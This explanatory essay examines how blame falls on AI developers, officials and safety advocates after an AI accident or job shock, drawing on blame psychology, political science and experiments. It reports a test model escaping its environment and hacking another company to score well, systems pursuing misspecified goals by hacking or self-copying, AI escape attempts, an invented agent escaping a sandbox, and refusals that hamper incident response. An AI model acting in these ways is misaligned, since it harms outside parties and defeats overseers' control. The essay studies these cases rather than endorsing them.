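# Who gets blamed after an AI disaster or mass layoffs, and what happens to those who warned

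## What vindication and scapegoating would mean here

AI safety is both a research field and a movement. Its members argue that artificial intelligence could do serious harm, and they ask for precautions in advance. If the harm comes, people will look for someone to blame. They could blame the developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), the employers who put the systems to work, or the governments that chose how far to regulate them. They could also blame the people who gave the warning, since some of those people also build the systems they warn about.

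### Who the advocates are

A safety advocate is a person or group that publicly warns of serious harm from AI and asks for precautions. Some are academics, such as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Others work for nonprofits such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which now pay for online videos about the danger. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such groups over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research, test models for the companies that make them. These companies also employ safety staff, a few of whom resign to speak publicly. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Protest groups are the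 smallest part of the movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended Stop the AI Race's rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

Some of the people who warned about AI also run the companies that build it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The movement also has financial and career ties to the companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now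 criticises it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many advocates risk being "too cozy" with the companies.

The overlap affects blame in two ways. First, a developer who has warned of a harm cannot later claim to be surprised by it. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed that regulators hold developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Under that scheme, a chief executive's public warnings would be good evidence that he foresaw the harm. Second, the overlap exposes advocates who have built nothing to blame. A voter who sees a professor's name beside Altman's on a statement may well conclude that they belong to one camp. That would be a mistaken description of opinion in the field. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company tie, in which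 over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

### What they warned of

The warnings fall into two groups. One concerns accidents and loss of control, which would show up as an AI incident, meaning a visible event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave a fairly exact version of this warning in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. They argued that developers train a system with a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system may learn a goal that fits the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. If it can act by itself, it may pursue that goal by hacking, winning people's trust or copying itself across servers. Without enough caution,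 they wrote, humans could irreversibly lose control of such systems, and one possible result is large-scale loss of life.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the likelihood of extreme control failures as highly contentious among experts. It also noted that the 2023 extinction statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. So readers have to check the wording of a warning before crediting its signatories with foreseeing a particular event.

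The other family concerns work. A job shock is a fast and widely noticed loss of jobs that people attribute, rightly or not, to AI. On 28 May 2025 Amodei said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He recognized that his position was awkward. He said developers were telling people to worry about where their own technology was going, and critics answered that he was hyping it.

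### Being right, being believed, and gaining influence

Vindication is recognition that a warning was right. Political vindication also requires that the person who gave the warning gain trust or influence. A warning can therefore be right without being recognized as right, or be recognized without bringing the person who gave it trust or influence.

Whether an advocate is proved right depends on how closely the event matches what they said. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to score well on the test. This closely fits the early steps of the argument in *Science* but not the last, because people regained control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has a similar partial claim to being right. She told a Senate committee in September 2024 that the leading companies did not know whether they would be able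 to steer the machines they were trying to build. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident.

People may come to believe a warning late, or before there is evidence for it. A former official of the British government's AI Security Institute told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that until recently people often dismissed warnings about AI systems acting against their users' wishes as science fiction. Fear of mass layoffs, by contrast, persists, according to Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, although economists at Goldman Sachs say that no AI-driven wave of layoffs has happened yet.

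Influence is even further off. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz relays an account of how Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to meet one representative and found about six coming through the room with questions. Mowshowitz shares the advocates' concerns, so he has reason to find this encouraging. The account is good evidence that advocates can meet lawmakers, but that is still well short of getting a law passed.

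Warners can benefit from what researchers call a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and widely seen event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Some AI security experts had said for years that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. Two effects work against warners. The messenger effect is people's tendency to dislike whoever delivers bad news, even someone who did not cause it. The false-alarm effect is the loss of trust in a source whose earlier warnings were not followed by the event.

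### Four outcomes

An advocate could come out of an AI disaster or a job shock in any of four positions.

| Outcome | After an accident | After a job shock |
|---|---|---|
| Heeded | Legislators require the outside audits that advocates had asked for | The government adopts something like Amodei's proposed tax on AI companies' revenue |
| Proved right but ignored | An inquiry confirms the warning and the rules stay as they were | Unemployment rises as forecast and help for workers comes late or never |
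| Blamed for the event | Critics say that advocates funded, built or approved the system | Workers blame the executive who forecast the losses and sold the software |
| Blamed for the public's reaction | Critics say that alarm led to panic, violence or bad laws | Critics say that forecasts frightened workers and gave employers an excuse for cuts |

Being heeded before the event is the hardest of these to observe, because if a precaution works, no disaster follows and the warning looks like a false alarm to outsiders.

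An advocate can experience several outcomes at once because she faces several audiences. A legislator may ask her for advice the same week an industry group accuses her of frightening the public. Advocates can also be blamed for how people react to their warnings before any disaster happens. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", a hostile name for advocates who warn of extinction.

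### Telling scapegoating from fair criticism

Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this from the purely causal sense in which a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour. Blame also differs from owing compensation, since a court can make a company pay for damage even if nobody thinks the company did anything morally wrong.

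Scapegoating means blaming a person or group for a harm out of proportion to what they did to cause it or failed to do to prevent it. Philosophers often define it more narrowly. *Guilt, blame, and oppression* (Edell, 2022) describes a shift of unwarranted blame onto marginalised groups and away from those who benefit from the existing arrangement. Safety advocates with rich donors and meetings in Congress are hardly marginalised, but the point about who escapes blame still applies well. *Who Gets the Blame?* (Yu, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a leader facing a systemic failure either accepts the blame or pins it on someone else, typically a person with few connections. If advocates resemble the people in that model, a small protest group or a lone former employee is more likely to be scapegoated than Amodei.

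Scapegoating differs from two related ideas, blame avoidance and the moral crumple zone. Blame avoidance is anything officials and organisations do to avoid being blamed for a failure, and scapegoating is only one method. Companies accused of misconduct may also portray a whistleblower as disloyal or opportunistic, according to The Decision Lab's summary of work by Roulet and Pichler. "Moral crumple zone" is Madeleine Elish's term for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving Uber car whose safety driver was charged with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the cyclist. Most advocates are too far from a system's operation to be blamed this way, but an evaluator who tested it or a safety engineer on duty when it failed could be.

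Three questions help to tell scapegoating from criticism that has grounds:

1. What did the advocates do, or leave undone, that made the harm likelier or worse?
2. What power did they have to prevent it?
3. Do others who had more power receive less blame?

Blame is scapegoating to the degree that the answers are "little", "little" and "yes".

In an invented case, a developer tests an unreleased AI agent, a system that operates computers by itself. The agent escapes and disables a hospital group's booking system for three days. The developer's chief executive had warned of such an accident in speeches and had approved the test. An outside evaluator had seen the agent probing the limits of its test environment and told only the company, as its contract required. A protest group had stood outside the developer's office asking for a halt. A senator whose committee had shelved a bill on inspections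 now blames "the doomers".

The senator's charge is scapegoating when applied to the protest group, which contributed nothing to the harm and could not have stopped the test. The evaluator is a harder case. It had some power, because it could have refused a contract that forbade publication, and people may fairly criticise it for signing. If it gets more blame than the company that ignored its report, though, the criticism has become scapegoating. The chief executive contributed most and could have cancelled the test, and his speeches make his position worse because they prove that he knew. The senator also had power that the protesters lacked, and the word "doomers" draws attention away from the committee.

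The protest group would bear some responsibility for the length of the outage, though still none for the escape, if safeguards it had campaigned for made a commercial AI model refuse to help the hospital's engineers analyse the attack. Such a case is plausible, since Hugging Face's chief executive complained of similar refusals after the July breach. The same three questions apply to blame for the public's reaction, with the reaction in place of the harm.

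### Why an accident and a job shock may end differently

An accident has a date, a place and a named system, so investigators can ask who ran the system, who approved the run and who had heard a warning. They can then compare the event with what advocates had said. But this depends on someone disclosing the accident. The public learned of the July breach because two companies chose to disclose it, and Toner points out that no current policy on frontier AI risk would have required them to.

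Job losses result from thousands of separate decisions, and the people who make them also supply the explanation. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In July 2026 AI was the most common stated reason for the fifth month running, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). By November employers had cited market and economic conditions most often for three months, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026), which uses the same series. Of the 75,321 cuts announced in November, employers attributed 25,107 to those conditions and 20,992 to AI, according to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026). Closures and restructuring accounted for many of the rest. Announced cuts for the year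 to November were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general shock.

Employers' stated reasons are also weak evidence of why they cut jobs. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford researcher on AI and work, told The Irish Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work, and that he thought many announcements were meant to impress investors. Citing AI also lets managers present their own choice as something technology forced on the company.

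The larger effect on jobs may never be announced. CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had slowed American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. According to a Columbia management scholar, this happened mainly through weaker hiring of junior workers. A graduate who gets no interviews is harmed too, but has no dismissal letter and no particular employer to be angry with.

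An accident could therefore vindicate advocates sooner than a job shock could, and the search for culprits would also be quicker. People could argue for years over whether a job shock had happened and whether AI caused it. Amodei's forecast is already disputed in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. But Amodei said only that the losses "could" happen, and his five-year window runs until May 2030. If they do happen by then, the people who lose their jobs will have reason to remember him both for his warning and because Anthropic sells the kind of software he said could replace them.

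## Theories of how blame is assigned after a crisis

Whether workers would blame someone like Amodei for job losses he predicted depends partly on how people assign blame, and psychologists disagree about this. Some think people mostly reason from what a person did, knew and could have done. Others think people often start with whom they dislike and interpret the facts to fit. After a crisis, many of the people who supply those facts are also trying to avoid blame, a problem political scientists study.

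### The path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of several questions that people ask in a fairly regular order:

1. Did an event break a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it?
3. Did they mean to?
4. If they did, were their reasons good enough?
5. If they did not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

If no person or group caused the event, observers may feel angry or frightened, but they have nobody to blame. Observers blame people most for harm they intended, unless the reasons justify it, as self-defence can. They blame someone for unintended harm only when they think the person had an obligation to prevent it and could have foreseen and stopped it.

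Blame also requires grounds. People accept "it's just wrong" without an explanation, but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the model, argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame because it burdens everyone involved. Someone who blames safety advocates therefore has to name something they did or failed to do, which other people can check.

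To apply the steps to the invented hospital outage, suppose a regulator had the power to inspect such tests but did not inspect this one. The advocate is the outside evaluator, who warned only the developer. Everyone can agree that the event broke a norm, so the differences begin at the second step.

| Step | Developer | Regulator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Built and ran the agent | Contributed only by failing to act | Contributed only by staying silent in public |
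| Intention | Meant to run the test but not to cause the outage | None | None |
| Obligation | Clear | Clear if the law required inspections, weaker if it only allowed them | Disputed, since the contract demanded secrecy |
| Capacity | Could have cancelled the test | Could have inspected, but had not heard of the danger | Foresaw the danger and could have gone public, but could not stop the test |
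| Likely result | Heavy blame | Some blame, and little if inspections were optional | Some blame, and little if observers accept the contract as an excuse |

The protest group outside the developer's office escapes blame at the second step, since it neither ran the test nor knew about it. A critic who wants to blame the group has to argue that it helped cause what happened, perhaps because its talk of all-powerful AI attracted investors. The causal claim can be quite weak, since Malle and colleagues think that even a modest causal role is enough to make observers go on to ask about intention, obligation and capacity.

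A warning can count against the person who gave it, because knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care. On this model, blame also requires some capacity to prevent the harm, so the warning counts much more against a chief executive who could have cancelled the test than against a professor who could only publish. But people's judgments of capacity depend on which alternatives they think of. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew their attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. Similarly, people could blame an evaluator more for an AI accident if it occurred to them that the evaluator could have phoned a newspaper.

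Layoffs, by contrast, are intentional, so observers look at the employer's reasons. "AI now does this work" can serve as a justification if listeners believe that a firm that refuses to automate will fail. Amodei is harder to classify because he intentionally sells the software but does not choose the dismissals. An economist who has only written about job losses should escape blame altogether.

When Malle and colleagues proposed the model, most of the evidence concerned single steps, and they admitted that few studies had directly tested the effect of obligation. The first tests of the complete model came from their own laboratory. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since turned its steps into yes-or-no questions for mock jurors judging harms that involve AI. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply that Barbara Spellman co-wrote, disputes the order of the steps, arguing that people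 may revise their view of the cause while they are deciding whom to blame. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models. If people can blame a victim, they could also blame an advocate who did no harm.

### Dislike first, reasons afterwards

In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) accepts that people consider intention, causation and foresight, which he treats as kinds of personal control, but argues that they first react to the event and everyone involved. In his culpable control model, this reaction is almost immediate and may come from a person's reputation, attractiveness or social group as well as from the person's actions. A negative reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate how much control the disliked person had, accept weaker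 evidence against that person, or look for evidence that supports the blame they already want to assign.

Alicke's best-known experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation* (1992), concerned a speeding driver who has an accident. People named the driver as the main cause more often when he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. But they may have taken the cocaine as evidence that he was a more reckless driver in general, which would be consistent with the path model.

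A second experiment, which leaves less room for other explanations, described a homeowner who shot someone he took for an intruder. Some participants learned that the victim was a violent burglar, and others that he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, collecting clothes for a beach trip. They then rated how much various facts had contributed to the shooting, including that the homeowner had drunk two beers and was in a bad mood. Participants gave these facts a greater causal role when the victim was the boyfriend, although the victim's identity could not have changed how the beer affected the homeowner's judgment. The causal ratings also did not account for the difference in blame between the two groups. Alicke concludes that people assigned blame first and then adjusted their causal ratings to support it, but he acknowledges that few experiments had shown such a direct effect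 when he wrote.

Under this model, safety advocates' reputation before a disaster affects how much they are blamed afterward. Two people who read the same account of the hospital outage could disagree about the evaluator because one of them already thinks of evaluators as "doomers". Alicke also points out that people blame others for having given up control earlier, as when someone locks himself out of the house with an appliance running. Observers could likewise blame the evaluator for agreeing to a secrecy contract.

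Alicke expects a mitigating fact to reduce blame more when observers learn it before the harm than after it. That gives an evaluator a reason to publish the terms of its contracts before any harm occurs, when nobody has yet accused it of using them as an excuse.

### Guilt, lost control and the choice of a scapegoat

Neither model explains why people would want to blame someone who had little to do with the event. *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012) proposes two motives. The first is to relieve guilt, since people who suspect that they or their group share responsibility can feel better by blaming someone else. The second is to feel in control, since a disaster with an identifiable culprit is less frightening than one nobody understands.

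In their first study, 114 people on an American university campus filled out questionnaires. One group answered questions linking their own habits, such as driving when they could walk, to environmental damage. Another read that the damage came from unknown sources, and a third answered neutral questions about everyday life. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment. The neutral group averaged 3.94, the group asked about their habits 4.53, and the group told the sources were unknown 4.66. Statistical tests linked the habits group's higher ratings to guilt and the unknown-sources group's to a reduced sense of control, as the model predicts.

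The neutral group had read nothing about environmental dangers, so fear alone might have raised the other two scores. The second study therefore gave all 61 students the same frightening article about climate change and varied only the cause it named. Before judging international corporations, students wrote about either being a good person or something they controlled, as a way to restore their self-image. Among students told that young Americans like themselves were responsible, those who wrote about being good gave the corporations 2.90, against 4.15 for those who wrote about control. Among students told that nobody knew the cause, those who wrote about control gave 2.92, against 4.37 for those who wrote about being good. Each writing task lowered the score only under the matching threat, which is better evidence for two separate motives than the first study offers.

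The third study, with 64 students, tested who can serve as a scapegoat. Participants judged either oil companies or the Amish, a religious community known for avoiding modern technology, and then reported their own guilt. Students who had read that their age group caused climate change felt less guilty after judging oil companies (3.17) than after judging the Amish (4.25). Rothschild and colleagues conclude that a scapegoat has to look capable of having done the harm. Unexpectedly, students who had read that the cause was unknown felt guiltier after judging oil companies than after judging the Amish.

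These studies are small, and the second had only about ten people in each condition. Oil companies do contribute to climate change, so part of what the scale measures is fair criticism. The differences between groups are informative, but the scores do not show how much of the blame was undeserved. The follow-up, *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, comes closer to job losses. In it, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues varied the stated cause of working-class Americans' suffering and offered illegal immigrants as a possible scapegoat. They argue that outrage at a third party can serve to reduce guilt about what one's own group has done.

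After an AI accident, both motives could be active at once, because millions of people use the products and engineers often cannot explain why a system did what it did. The Amish result suggests, however, that a small protest group would make a poor scapegoat. This seems to conflict with Yu's mathematical model, in which a leader prefers to blame someone with few connections. Both could be true if the public wants a culprit who looks powerful while the leader wants one who cannot retaliate. The ideal scapegoat would then be a weak group with a reputation for secret influence. If this is right, we would expect accusers to talk more about advocates' donors and contacts than about what the advocates did.

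### Officials who want to avoid blame

Voters punish losses more than they reward gains. In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians therefore care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. He described how a politician can keep a dangerous subject off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or abandon an unpopular position and join the winning side. She can also give up her discretion, for example by tying a benefit to an automatic formula, so that nobody can hold her responsible for the result. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) describe the same motive in terms of losses, arguing that blame threatens the goals that officeholders pursued a public career to achieve.

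Advocates who hold no office cannot take decisions, so they are hard to blame for one, but they can create evidence. If an advocate writes to a committee chair to warn her about AI agents, the chair loses her best excuse, that nobody could have known. This gives her a reason to discredit the advocate, but she could also take the advocate's side. Weaver's theory allows both, and her choice should depend on public opinion. She will probably claim she always agreed with the advocates if voters have come round to their view, but attacking them carries less political risk if voters distrust them. The theory includes so many strategies that it could explain any behaviour unless a rule like this is fixed in advance.

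Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorted the methods into three kinds:

- *Presentation* covers what officials say, such as excuses, justifications and attempts to change the subject. It is the kind most likely to produce a speech against "doomers".
- *Agency* covers who formally holds responsibility. An official can give a risky task to a separate body or a contractor, which then stands first in line when the task goes wrong.
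- *Policy* covers how officials choose what to do, for instance by following a fixed procedure so that nobody can accuse them of bad judgment.

The agency kind probably poses the greatest long-term danger to advocates who succeed. Many of them want outside evaluators to approve AI systems before release. An evaluator with that job has an obligation to prevent harm and some capacity to do so, which makes it a proper target of blame under the path model, and the government that created the job can blame it too. An evaluator is in the worst position if it can inspect a system but cannot stop its release, because it still shares the responsibility.

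Blaming others can also reduce a politician's public support. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Politicians may not know or believe this, so the finding is better evidence about whether attacking advocates would work than about whether politicians will do it.

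*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, draws on fifteen cases to describe how officeholders and their critics fight over how severe a crisis was, then whether it was bad luck or somebody's fault, and then what policy should follow. Critics gain when people accept that the event was serious and had causes the government could have controlled, while officeholders gain when people see an isolated misfortune that the government handled well.

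Advocates in this contest want change. They have the freedom of having no office to lose, but they cannot appoint an inquiry and have no agency to speak for them. They benefit if the hospital outage looks like one example of a general problem, while a developer that wants to keep testing will describe it as a faulty setting in one test. Even if everyone agrees that the problem is general, opponents of regulation can still accuse advocates of using patients' suffering for a campaign. The theory therefore predicts that attacks on advocates will grow when their policy has a real chance. The fifteen cases studied suggest such patterns but are hardly enough to establish them, and the main antagonists were governments and their opponents rather than independent campaigners.

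### Would a "warning shot" bring regulation?

Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea of focusing events in the 1990s, defined them as events that are sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. An AI accident can meet these conditions if somebody discloses it, but a slow decline in hiring cannot because it is not sudden.

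Birkland's comparisons also showed that an event seldom changes policy by itself. After American earthquakes, scientists and engineers with ready-made proposals pressed Congress to reduce future damage. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. On this account, a disaster gives advocates an opening, and what happens next depends largely on what they have prepared.

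AI safety writers call an incident a warning shot if it is bad enough to alarm people but leaves them able to recover, and they disagree about how much good one would do. The security experts who spoke of a "Three Mile Island for AI" thought that governments would act after one. Joe Carlsmith was cautiously hopeful in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expected early failures to give people a chance to notice the danger and correct it. This is one reason he estimated a 40% chance that high-impact failures, if they occurred, would grow until humanity lost power. He also cautioned that people could notice a problem and still fail to solve it.

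Nate Soares disputed the hopeful view in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), citing covid as evidence. The pandemic killed millions of people and specialists had sensible proposals ready, yet governments did not even stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that if governments could not do that, they were unlikely to manage AI, which is harder to understand and more profitable.

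The history of this research is less discouraging than Soares suggests. In October 2014 the United States government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments for three years after nonfatal accidents at federal laboratories. After covid, it took until May 2025 for President Trump to order a suspension of federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. The response was probably faster in 2014 because nobody disputed what had happened in the laboratories, while people still argue about where covid came from. Scientists were also campaigning for restrictions in the summer of 2014, as Birkland would expect. An AI accident with a clear cause and modest damage may therefore do more to bring about regulation than a larger one that nobody can explain.

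Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, raised a different doubt in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He argued that a company that caught its own AI trying to escape might not slow down or stop using it, because by then the system would be very valuable, colleagues could dismiss a single attempt as a fluke, and managers would fear that a competitor would carry on. The argument is persuasive for incidents that stay inside a company but applies less well to those that harm outsiders, because victims can go public and have no reason to protect the developer's schedule.

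The oldest of these arguments is that people's response to a danger depends on what others appear to think. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on the book about superintelligence, describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two others in the room, working for the experimenters, ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, and Yudkowsky doubted that any event would make it socially safe to worry about AI. The former AI Security Institute official said that people had dismissed these warnings as science fiction until recently, which gives some reason to think Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. Still, a lawmaker who worries in private is acting like the people in the experiment who noticed the smoke and didn't report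 it.

A more hopeful argument is that if enough people come to see AI development as shameful, recruits, investors and suppliers may abandon it without any new law. But shame spreads by association, so it could easily reach safety researchers who work for AI companies.

Carlsmith's position seems the best supported, though the response depends on a clear cause and on existing proposals. Neither side says much about what would happen to the people who gave warning, whom a government could still blame even if it adopted their rules.

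### When the theories predict blame of the warner

Each theory names a circumstance in which people should turn on a safety advocate, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Circumstance | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate could have prevented the harm (path model) | Blame rises with the power to prevent it, and powerless advocates mostly escape | People blame a protester as much as a chief executive who gave the same warning |
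| Observers already disliked the advocate (culpable control) | They see a larger causal role for her than other people do on the same facts | Prior dislike makes no difference when everyone reads the same facts |
| Nobody can explain the event, or the audience feels partly responsible, and the advocate looks influential (dual-motive model) | Blame rises, then falls once investigators establish a cause or the audience feels less guilty | Neither an unexplained cause nor a guilty audience increases the blame |
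| An official ignored a recorded warning from an advocate whom voters distrust (blame avoidance) | The official attacks her | Officials who never received a warning attack advocates just as often |
| The advocate's preferred law has a real chance of passing (crisis exploitation) | Its opponents question her motives | They attack advocates just as often when no law is in prospect |

The first two predictions differ when an unpopular protest group had no part in the accident. The path model predicts that people won't blame the group, while Alicke's model predicts that people who dislike it will see it as a partial cause. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same description of the accident, varying only how likeable the group is, and asking about both cause and blame. If people assign more of both to a disliked group, supporters of the path model could still reply that readers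 inferred hidden involvement, so the description would have to rule that out explicitly.

Real accusations are harder to interpret because different motives can produce the same speech. A senator who attacks "the doomers" after an accident may dislike them, fear for his seat or oppose their bill. The useful evidence comes from comparing senators who ignored a warning with senators who have the same dislikes but received no warning.

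## Experiments on who is blamed when an AI system does harm

Controlled experiments avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting real accusations. Three teams ran such experiments about chatbots and AI agents in 2026, while older research was about cars and aircraft. None of the three teams asked about safety advocates, so their results mostly show how people divide blame among a system's user, the company behind it and the system itself.

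### The nearest human

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone by studying accidents in highly automated systems, including the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height stalled the plane. Much of the blame went to the pilots. Elish compared them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

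Experiments on automated cars gave her partial support. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. Sydney Levine, who co-led the work, argued in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that such perceptions matter for how governments should regulate these vehicles. Matija Franklin and colleagues (2021) compared cars that drove themselves with cars that people drove, and their participants blamed the automated cars more than the human drivers in every situation tested. The two results are compatible if people generally judge machines harshly but shift blame to a human who was in the car and also made a mistake.

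In TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had left the driver less able to avoid the crash. This result is closer to what Elish worried about, and it fits poorly with the path model, in which blame for unintended harm depends on the capacity to prevent it.

### The death in Tempe

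On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system failed. Police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

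In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no Uber manager or engineer and no state official. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so it paid compensation without anyone having to prove it was at fault.

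The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber's cars to the state in 2016, but he suspended the company's permission to test there eight days after the crash.

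Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving programme, had warned executives by email that its cars were routinely in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The Information, a technology news site, reported this in December 2018, three months before the prosecutor cleared the company. So even when a recorded warning is good evidence that a company knew of a danger, it may not lead to charges against the company.

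Vasquez was partly responsible for the death, because watching the road was her job and she could probably have prevented it. But Uber had more control over the risk, and only she was prosecuted. This is partly because prosecutors need a specific act by a specific person, and a driver looking at a phone is much easier to present to a jury than a series of decisions about staffing and software.

### When the system chooses the method

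Vasquez was supervising a machine with one narrow task, whereas Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a general-purpose AI that can choose its own way of reaching a goal. They told British and American participants, recruited online, that a popular AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. In one version, a user named Henry Brown ordered the system to break into the bank. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and it chose to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the system began to pursue money and influence on its own.

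Participants rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so every party could receive a high one. A later study in the series added the developer to the parties being rated. The table gives the average ratings.

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
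| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user ordered the hack, and the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asked for money, and the developer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The user's blame dropped by 37 points when the AI chose the crime, but dropped no further when the AI also chose the goal. With about 50 people in each version, a small further drop could have gone undetected. Still, the pattern suggests that when people assign blame, they care more about who chose the illegal method than who wanted the money.

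Participants were also stricter with humans than with AIs. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told Brown to generate money and he decided to hack the bank, his average rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision.

### Developers that skipped or ignored tests

In the fourth version in the table, the developer found before release that its system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the fifth, the developer failed to run adequate security evaluations, which experts said could have revealed the problem. The 159 participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases, and the difference between 78 and 82 could easily be due to chance.

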